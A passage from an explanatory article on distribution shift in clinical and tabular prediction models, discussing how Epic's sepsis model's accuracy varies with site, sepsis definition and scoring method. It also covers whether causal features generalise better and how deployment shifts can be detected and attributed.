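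| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Cases that began in the emergency department | Score needed to detect 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 5.9% | 39% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 7.1% | 44% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.7% | 72% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 2.2% | 60% | 35 | 20% |

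All four systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so training in the wrong place is unlikely to be the main reason for the spread. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient arrives than sepsis that develops in hospital. The AUROC was indeed higher in the two systems where more cases began in the emergency department. Exclusions may also have contributed to the spread. The team left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the septic patients at Michigan but only 10% at Emory.

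The first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The second did better in every system, but it is a different type of model, and Epic built it to predict Sepsis-3, the definition Wong and colleagues used to test it. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from local tuning.

### How much depends on the definition of sepsis?

If two hospitals define sepsis differently, there is a concept shift between them even if their patients are alike. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the 2021 study, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the US government's health agencies and left out scores from after a doctor intervened. Singh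 says that Epic used a different definition and was not wrong in its analysis.

The best evidence on definitions concerns the second version of the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three sepsis definitions to the same 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system. This version had been trained on local data with Sepsis-3 labels.

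| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |

At least 3,466 visits counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. The model had a higher AUROC under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, the definition it had learned to predict. Timing may be one reason, because Dutta and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, and a later onset gives the model more measurements and often clearer signs. But under Sepsis-3, a larger share of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, partly because more patients met that definition.

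The choice of patients had an even larger effect. With the definition fixed at Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In two thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Including many low-risk patients makes ranking easier, even if the model is just as accurate for each kind of patient. A hospital that tests the model only on admitted patients could therefore report a much lower AUROC without any concept shift.

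A model's measured performance also depends on how it is scored. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). When they used the highest relevant score for each hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.86. When they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, it averaged 0.62. At the same alert threshold, there were 6 false alerts for every correct one under the first method and 24 under the second.

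| What differs | What stays the same | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of sepsis | Version 2, patients | 0.85 to 0.94 | Dutta and colleagues |
| All visits, or only admissions through the emergency department | Version 2, definition | 0.89 or 0.75 | Dutta and colleagues |
| One score per stay, or hourly scores | Version 2, patients, definition | 0.86 or 0.62 | Tuttle and colleagues |
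| Health system | Version 2, definition | 0.82 to 0.92 | Wong and colleagues |
| Health system | Version 1, definition | 0.65 to 0.84 | Wong and colleagues |

Changing the definition moved the AUROC by up to 0.09, almost as much as the second version's AUROC varied between health systems. But the first version's AUROC varied by 0.19 between systems under a single definition, so labelling cannot be the main reason it worked better in some places than in others.

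The gap of at least 0.13 between Epic's original figures and the 0.63 at Michigan is harder to explain, because the hospital, the definition and the timing rules all changed at once. The change in definition could account for much of the gap if definitions matter as much for the first version as for the second. Scoring the first version on the same patients under both definitions would test this directly.

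### Predictions that come after the doctor's

A sepsis alert is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis. But medical records include signs that a doctor already suspects it, such as orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so it could seem to predict sepsis by detecting that a doctor had started to treat it.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of the Epic sepsis model in 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that the first version's AUROC in that study fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in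 two Houston emergency departments, where half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

In such cases the model can fail even at the hospital where it was tested. The test includes hours after a doctor has acted, but the alert has to work before then, when the record does not yet contain the doctor's orders. As in the asthma example, the data reflect the doctors' decisions as well as the patients' condition.

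The second version seems to depend less on these traces. In the four health systems, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues likewise conclude that performance was not significantly worse before doctors recognised sepsis. But in their results for Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions from before the first lactate test.

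### Models that kept their accuracy

Some of Epic's other models did about as well at new hospitals as the company had reported. Patel and colleagues collected 22 studies of its tools that covered more than 2.3 million patients.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Sudden deterioration on a ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
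| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

The clearest success is the model for deaths in intensive care, which the Mayo Clinic tested on 63,775 patients. The deterioration model also kept its accuracy on average, but its AUROC ranged from 0.63 in one group of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 in one group of surgical patients. The second sepsis model also partly succeeded. At Tufts, it had an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay without local tuning, at the top of the 0.83 to 0.86 range that Epic had reported for its own test sites.

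Death is easier to define than sepsis, which may have helped the intensive-care model. But a clear outcome does not guarantee good performance, since the model for deaths within a year did much worse than Epic had reported. It scored 0.82 among people aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two groups of cancer patients. Patients with the same serious disease have more similar risks, which makes them harder to rank.

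Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, which would make these averages too high. Their statement that none of Epic's tools exceeded 0.79 applies only to the five models with more than one study, so it leaves out the intensive care model.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can also stay accurate and still do harm if doctors use its predictions to choose treatments. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, but wants to spare patients the side effects when they are unlikely to live long. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, which are the ones that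 respond best to radiotherapy.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Without treatment, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours survive that long.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
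| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die. The model's AUROC improves because more of the patients it predicted would do badly now die, a concept shift that the model itself caused.

Conversely, a model's AUROC can fall because the model helps patients. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk. If doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk, they prevent 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would stop using it.

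Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But it would also reveal a change in the heart example, where the change is beneficial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed no one's treatment or the changes did not affect the outcome.

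These results show what can happen but not how often. The proofs about harm and AUROC assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The study contains simulations but no hospital data. The researchers recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

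The same problem complicates the sepsis results. At Mass General Brigham and Tufts, the second version ran silently, so its scores could not affect treatment, but staff in Wong and colleagues' four health systems received alerts. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts both can therefore help create the label the model predicted, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level in all four systems. All four had also used alerts from the first version, so the new alerts were less likely to change what doctors did.

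## Does it help to use only causal features?

Watermarks, landscape backgrounds and metal tokens on X-rays predicted the label in training without causing it, and they stopped predicting it reliably elsewhere. Training models only on causes of the outcome could avoid this problem, and theory supports doing so under strict conditions. But in a large test on real data, models restricted to causal features did no better in new domains than models that used every feature, and usually did worse.

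### The argument for causal features

Suppose that an outcome depends on its direct causes C in the same way everywhere:

Y = g(C) + noise

The noise is independent of the features and has variance σ². Everything except this mechanism may differ between domains, including how common the causes are and how the outcome affects other variables. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, such as when a hospital gives a drug to every patient.

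Under these conditions, the causal predictor g(C) has the smallest worst-case error over all interventions on variables other than Y. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, take this theorem as the starting point for their tests. For squared error, the proof is short. The causal predictor's error is σ² in every domain, because only the noise remains. Now take any rival predictor f and a domain in which an intervention fixes all the features at some value x, including the causes at c. The features then contain no information about the noise, so the rival's error is

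σ² + (g(c) − f(x))²

This is never below σ², and it is higher wherever the rival disagrees with g.

An example with a symptom shows what the theorem protects against. Let y = x + noise, where x is the only cause of y, and let the symptom be z = y + further noise. Both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The best predictor in training is the average of x and z, which has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, x alone. If another clinic's instrument reads z four units too high, the average's error rises to 4.5, while the causal predictor's stays at 1. But if the instrument reads only one unit too high, the average still does better, with an error of 0.75.

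The theorem therefore implies only that no other predictor has a better worst case. Another predictor may still be more accurate in the next domain, because the worst case may never occur. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best out-of-domain accuracy only after a strong shift. The theorem also requires that the data include every direct cause.

### How much must a relation weaken?

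Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulated the choice between causal features and all features. A version with only two features is easy to solve by hand:

y = x + s·r + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a non-causal one, and s is the strength of the link between r and the outcome. The variables x, r and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In training, s = 1, so a model with both features learns to predict x + r, and a model with only the causal feature learns to predict x. Their squared errors in deployment are

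both features: (1 − s)² + 1

x alone: s² + 1

| Strength s in deployment | Error with both features | Error with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The first error minus the second is 1 − 2s, so the causal predictor has the lower error only when s is below 0.5, meaning the non-causal link has lost more than half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues' simulation, which had several non-causal features, showed the same pattern at the two values they tried. Using all features was better at s = 1, and using only the causal feature was better at s = −1.

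A developer can also give r partial weight. If s can be anything between 0 and 1, either predictor's error can reach 2, but the error of x + 0.5·r never exceeds 1.25.

The feature r is more naturally seen as a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about a hidden cause. Read as a mechanism, the formula would instead make r a cause of y whose effect changes. To model the proxy, let y = x + u + noise, where u is hidden, and let r have correlation s with u while all variances stay at 1. The errors are then 3 − 2s with both features and 2 with x alone, and they again cross at s = 0.5.

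### Searching for stable relations

The theorem assumes that someone knows which features are causes. Two methods try to learn this from data that cover several domains.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction in 2016. It relies on P(Y|C) staying the same across domains if C contains all the direct causes of the outcome Y and the mechanism by which they affect Y is fixed. The method tests every subset of the features, keeps each subset for which P(Y|subset) appears to be the same in all training domains, and returns only the features common to all the kept subsets. Under suitable conditions, these features are direct causes of the outcome (Zuo and Wang, 2026, *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*).

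Suppose the features are smoking and a recorded cough, the outcome is lung disease, and clinics differ both in how many of their patients smoke and in how they record coughs. Smoking alone passes the test. The empty subset fails because lung disease is more common where more patients smoke, and any subset that includes the cough also fails. The method therefore returns smoking. But if the clinics hardly differ, every subset passes, including the empty one, and the method returns nothing. The number of subsets doubles with each new feature, so 20 features give more than a million.

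Images pose a further problem, because no single pixel is a cause of the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, therefore learns its own features. It looks for a representation φ, computed from the input, on which one final predictor w is the best choice in every training domain at once:

minimise over φ and w: Σ Rₑ(w∘φ), such that w minimises Rₑ(w′∘φ) over all w′ in every training domain e

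Rₑ is the average loss in domain e, and w∘φ means applying w to the output of φ. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise over f: Σ [Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero when making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that domain. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

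The two-feature example shows how this can work with two training domains, s = 1 and s = 0.5, and predictors of the form x + c·r. The slope is 2c(c − s), which is zero in both domains only if c = 0. With a large λ, IRM therefore uses x alone, the causal predictor. Standard training on the pooled data would give c = 0.75.

IRM can fail if there is a second unstable feature. Suppose the strengths of two non-causal features are 1 and 0.5 in one domain, and 0.5 and 1 in the other. The predictor x + 0.75·r₁ + 0.75·r₂ then has a slope of zero in both domains. Its error is 1.125, compared with 2.25 for x alone, so IRM selects it. If both strengths become −1 in deployment, its error is 7.125, compared with 3 for x alone. A third training domain where both strengths are 1 would rule this predictor out, but real data often have many unstable features and only a few domains.

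Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For linear models, IRM can need more training domains than there are unstable features. For non-linear models, it can fail badly unless the deployment data resemble the training data, in which case standard training works anyway. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, compared many methods on image benchmarks and found that none, including IRM, systematically beat standard training.

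### Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested causal features directly. They used 14 of the 15 TableShift tasks and added two others, on the use of health care and on poverty. For each task they consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features into groups:

- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
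- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones, plus those that may affect the outcome or that both affect it and respond to it.
- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

In the diabetes task, for example, education and past smoking count as causal. Body mass index is arguably causal because obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal. State and survey year are in none of these groups.

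| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Examples of causal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | Age, sex, race, place of birth |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | Age, education, registration to vote |
| Correct answer in a tutoring program | 15 | 13 | 9 | Skill tested, number of hints |
| Long stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | Age, gender, ethnicity, height, weight |

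They trained about 42,000 models, including tree-based models, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. For each method and feature set, they chose the settings with the best in-domain validation accuracy, then measured accuracy in-domain and out-of-domain.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the best accuracy both in-domain and out-of-domain, within the margin of error. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal ones in every task. Causal features also did not make accuracy more stable. The shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller gap only for death in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

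Adding anti-causal features (effects of the outcome) to the causal or arguably causal ones also improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks that had them, even though the theorem gives most reason to distrust these features. On their own, they did no better in-domain than a constant prediction, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-domain.

Automatic methods did not make the causal approach work any better. Eight tasks had enough training domains to test IRM and four related methods, and none of these beat a standard model that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any features in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, an older method for finding causes, did so in four of 14. It identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as one cause of unemployment, though this is better seen as an effect.

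Nastl and Hardt trained another 460,000 models to check whether misclassifying a few features as causal or non-causal could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set and tried 500 random subsets per task. The only subsets that clearly beat the full set were in the tutoring task, and all of them left out the skill that a question tested. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others. Leaving out a feature can therefore help in a new domain even when that feature is a cause.

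The 16-out-of-16 result for the strictly causal features is less informative than it appears. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. A model of income without education or occupation leaves out major causes, as does a model of intensive-care stays without vital signs, so the theorem does not apply to either. The arguably causal set comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, and its shift gap was statistically indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 tasks. The study is strong evidence against dropping every feature whose causal role is uncertain, but weaker evidence that clearly non-causal features add much.

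### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski and colleagues argue that Nastl and Hardt's study did not test the theory, because many of the chosen causal features had unstable relations with the outcome. They examined the study's own measurements of concept shift for the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage. In the income task, place of birth and race showed large concept shifts. In the public-insurance task, so did age, difficulty with vision and cognitive difficulty. Many of the non-causal features showed little or no shift. They conclude that either the features were sorted wrongly or hidden confounders were present, and that a model with all features benefited from the stable non-causal ones.

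The observation helps explain the results, but it does not show that the sorting was wrong. The measured relation between a single feature and the outcome can change even if the full mechanism is fixed. For example, the relation between place of birth and income can differ between regions because education differs, even if place of birth and education together affect income in the same way everywhere.

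The public-insurance task has a simpler problem, which is a lack of overlap between the training and deployment data. Models are trained on people without a disability and deployed on people with one. The census survey counts anyone with serious difficulty in hearing, vision or cognition as having a disability. These three difficulties are among the eight "causal" columns, so each of those columns has the same value for everyone in the training data, and no model could learn its effect. A causal model would therefore fail even if the mechanism were stable.

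Machlanski and colleagues also criticise the study for not checking that features were stable before including them. Such a check needs labels from several domains. If these include the deployment domain, the developer already has the labels that the method was supposed to do without. A check that uses only the training domains amounts to a form of invariant causal prediction, which rarely returned any features on these tasks. And if instability is enough to rule out a feature as causal, no experiment could show that causal features generalise badly.

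### When a cause is missing

Both sides agree that the data probably leave out some causes. As the formula for hidden causes showed, P(Y|X) can then change between domains even if X contains only true causes. Zuo and Wang use a small model to show why a non-causal feature can help in this situation:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

All the terms on the right are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The data contain C₂ and X but not C₁. X doesn't affect Y, but it is a proxy for the hidden cause C₁. The best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂, and the best prediction from both features is 1.5·C₂ + 0.5·X. If a developer trains on the original distribution, the formulas imply these errors in deployment:

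| Change in deployment | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| The average of C₁ rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| X gains extra noise with standard deviation 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| X gains extra noise with standard deviation 4 | 2 | 5.5 |

When the hidden cause shifts, the causal predictor has more than three times the error of the one that includes the proxy. Leaving out the proxy helps only if the proxy becomes unreliable, which here requires extra noise with a standard deviation above √2 (about 1.4). Zuo and Wang found the same pattern in simulations with perturbations of up to 4.

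This suggests another reason why models trained on all features did well in Nastl and Hardt's study. Ten of the 16 tasks come from national surveys whose questions are much the same in every domain, and two more come from the records of a single hospital. The links between proxies and hidden causes may therefore have been unusually stable. The X-rays with metal tokens came from hospitals with different equipment and very different rates of pneumonia, so a non-causal feature could do far more harm there.

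Reddy and colleagues also attribute the failure of causal and invariant methods to hidden confounders. In one of their simulations, the confounder took values in the new domains that it never took in training. Linear regression recovered the correct relation between the features and the outcome once it also received information about each domain.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Let a hidden confounder u equal 0 in one training domain and 2 in another, with

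x = u + noise

y = x + 2u

A regression on the pooled data learns y ≈ 1 + 2x, because it attributes part of the confounder's effect to x. In a new domain where u = 10, it predicts an average outcome of 21, when the true average is 30. If we add a column with the domain's average of x, which equals u, the regression learns y = x + 2·(domain average), which is also correct in the new domain. Calculating this average requires no labels from the new domain. But the method works only because the average of x reveals the confounder, so the correction would be wrong if x were also measured on a different scale in the new domain.

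### An information measure with impossible values

Reddy and colleagues also offer a general theory, based on mutual information. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(A;B|C) is the same quantity when C is already known. Let φ be the features that a model computes, Ŷ its prediction and E the domain. The information that the prediction contains about the outcome is then

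I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − ½·I(φ;E|Y) + ½·I(Y;E) + ½·I(φ;E) − ½·I(Y;E|φ) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

I(φ;Y|E) measures how informative the features are within each domain, and I(φ;Y|Ŷ) is the information that the final prediction does not use. The four terms between them describe differences between domains. For example, I(Y;E) measures the change in outcome frequency, and I(Y;E|φ) measures concept shift.

This identity is correct. But Reddy and colleagues go further, and argue that the four middle terms cancel when a hidden confounder shifts and either the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. Models should then learn relations specific to each domain and not only those common to all. For the case where the features cause the outcome, the argument in Reddy and colleagues' conference slides rests on two inequalities:

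I(φ;E|Y) ≥ I(φ;E)

I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|φ)

A basic rule of information theory, the chain rule, implies that

I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|Y) = I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ)

The first inequality implies that the left side is zero or negative, and the second implies that the right side is zero or positive. Both can therefore hold only if both sides are zero, which is the cancellation that the theorem was meant to prove. A causal graph does not guarantee this cancellation, because it shows which variables can be related but not how strongly.

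A more obvious problem with the 2025 preprint is that it reports impossible values of concept shift, I(Y;E|X), for seven of its eight tasks. The values are between 1.88 and 2.13, but the outcomes in these tasks are all yes-or-no, so there is at most one bit of uncertainty to remove. Using natural units would not explain the values, because the limit would then be 0.69.

These values are also inconsistent with the preprint's other figures. By the chain rule, concept shift must equal I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E). For the income task, this gives 0.075 + 0.168 − 0.147 = 0.096, but the preprint reports 2.059.

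The other figures cannot simply replace the faulty ones either. For public insurance, the preprint reports a change in outcome frequency of 0.412 bits. But in TableShift, 22.4% of people without a disability and 63.6% of people with one have public insurance, and this difference can amount to at most about 0.13 bits. One likely cause of the errors is that the preprint applies an estimator meant for continuous quantities to data with many yes-or-no and categorical columns. Its tests of whether the values differ from zero would not reveal such an error, because they only compare repeated estimates from the same method.

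The study appeared at a conference in 2026. The slides omit the table of shift measures, but the code that Reddy and colleagues released for the conference version still calculates one with the same estimation toolbox, so the method seems not to have changed. Their claims about which information terms rise and fall with accuracy depend on similar estimates and deserve little weight.

The accuracies do not depend on these estimates. The next table gives average out-of-domain accuracy over eight TableShift tasks, with the features sorted as Nastl and Hardt sorted them. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, and V-REx penalises differences in loss between domains.

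| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

All five methods did better with all features than with only the causal ones, but most of the gain usually came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features raised XGBoost's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered the accuracy of three other methods. The low scores of IRM and V-REx are weak evidence against those methods, because the preprint averaged over randomly chosen settings instead of tuning each method.

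The general explanation also still holds. A proxy for a hidden cause can reduce concept shift, as the English-ability column may have done for Puerto Rico. Reddy and colleagues present this as a general result for informative non-causal features, but it requires the proxy's link to the hidden cause to stay roughly the same. The reason to drop the prescription in the dementia example was that the two clinics followed different prescribing rules, which broke this condition. Being non-causal would not have been a sufficient reason to drop it. In the asthma example, a rule to keep only causes would have kept the misleading feature, because asthma does affect the risk of death.

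## How can one find out what changed, and what can be repaired?

Whether to keep or drop a feature such as a prescription depends on what has changed. New inputs are usually easy to collect and can show that P(X) has changed, but detecting a change in P(Y|X) from inputs alone requires further assumptions.

### Why new inputs are not enough

The proof takes two lines. Let P_dep(x) be the distribution of the new inputs, and imagine two worlds:

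world 1: P(x, y) = P_dep(x) · P_train(y|x)

world 2: P(x, y) = P_dep(x) · R(y|x), where R is any other relation between inputs and outcome

The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so a calculation that uses only training data and unlabelled inputs behaves the same way in both. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, collecting more unlabelled inputs improves the estimate of P(X) but does not help distinguish such worlds.

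An added assumption can settle the question, but the answer then depends on that assumption. Suppose a diagnostic test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%. At a clinic where half the patients are ill, its accuracy is 85%. At a new site, 32% of people test positive.

| Assumption | People who are ill at the new site | Accuracy at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 30% | 89% |
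| Label shift | 10% | 77% |

The same 32% could therefore mean that accuracy has risen by 4 points or fallen by 8. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and proves that no method can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier from unlabelled inputs unless the assumptions leave only one possible P(Y|X).

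"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" proposes a method for estimating a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases, and it often works well in practice. If the model is right on 85% of held-out training cases, the developer finds the confidence level that 85% of those cases exceed. The share of new cases above that level is the estimated accuracy. On image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

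In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead train a network that can generate many slightly different versions of itself, and record how much these versions disagree with the original on held-out data. The method raises an alarm when disagreement on new inputs is unusually high. They prove that it detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift.

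Neither method would have detected the problem in the asthma example, because both use only the inputs, which had the same distribution at both hospitals.

### How many labels does it take?

Labels from the deployment domain remove the ambiguity. Suppose a model's accuracy was 90% on a large test set, and a hospital wants to know whether it has fallen to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The usual approximation for the number of randomly chosen labelled cases is

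n = [(1.645 · √(0.9 · 0.1) + 0.842 · √(0.85 · 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. For a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75%, the formula gives about 420. Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids the normal approximation and holds for any accuracy, gives a more cautious figure of about 1,800.

Knowing which subgroup to check can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to detect a change. In the asthma example, the overall death rate rose only from 9.0% to 10.2%, which would take roughly 3,600 patients to detect. Among asthmatics it rose from 6.5% to 18.5%, which would take about 40 asthmatics to detect, or a sample of about 400 patients if one in ten has asthma.

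Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that runs a new test every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over a year in which nothing changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. This guarantee needs no assumption about the kind of shift.

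Estimating a deployed model's error rate takes fewer true labels if a second model guesses the missing ones. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with 8% of the guessed labels on a large unlabelled sample. On a small labelled sample, it disagrees with 9% of the guessed labels but 14% of the true ones. The guesses therefore understate the error rate by about 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 8 + (14 − 9) = 13%. This estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, but it is more precise if they are good.

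Their alarm can be slow because it depends on the average error since monitoring began. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 20%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the average takes another 50 weeks to reach the threshold. Restarting the average at intervals would shorten this delay, but the limit on false alarms would then have to hold across all the restarts combined.

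### Which mechanism caused the drop?

Cai and colleagues' method divides a drop between P(X) and P(Y|X). Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide it among all the mechanisms in a causal graph. Their method requires the graph and data on all its variables from both domains, including outcomes:

1. Use the graph to write the joint distribution as one factor for each variable given its direct causes.
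2. For each factor, train classifiers to tell training cases from deployment cases. Their outputs give a weight for each training case that imitates a change in that factor alone.
3. For every combination of factors, multiply the weights and calculate the weighted average loss. This estimates the loss if only those factors had changed.
4. For each factor, calculate how much the loss rises when that factor changes too, and average this over all the orders in which the factors could change. This average is called a Shapley value.

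The example of office and farm workers shows why the order of the changes matters. The error rate was 12% in training and 29% in deployment. It would be 18% if only the mix of jobs changed, and 26% if only the relation between job and income changed. Changing the mix therefore adds 6 percentage points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 4.5. Changing the relation adds 14 points if it comes first and 11 if it comes second, an average of 12.5. The two averages add up to the full 17-point rise in the error rate.

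Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained the model at four hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing many older patients from the data, and tested it at four hospitals in the South. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, was 0.0366 higher in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the change in age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then closed 36.6% of the gap. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients, with or without the original data.

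The result shows that the method can detect a shift the researchers created and that its output can guide data collection. It does not show that the other 70.5% was assigned to the right mechanisms, because nobody knows the correct assignment for that share.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. When the person who had drawn the reference outlines changed, differences in drawing accounted for 7.4 points of lost overlap (± 8.9) and differences in the images for 1.6 (± 7.1). When the hospital changed, the figures were 2.6 (± 5.8) for drawing and 6.5 (± 9.1) for the images. These averages suggest that the repair in the first case is to agree on how to draw outlines, and in the second to make the scanners' images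 more alike. But the data came from only 53 patients, and the spread is larger than the average in every case.

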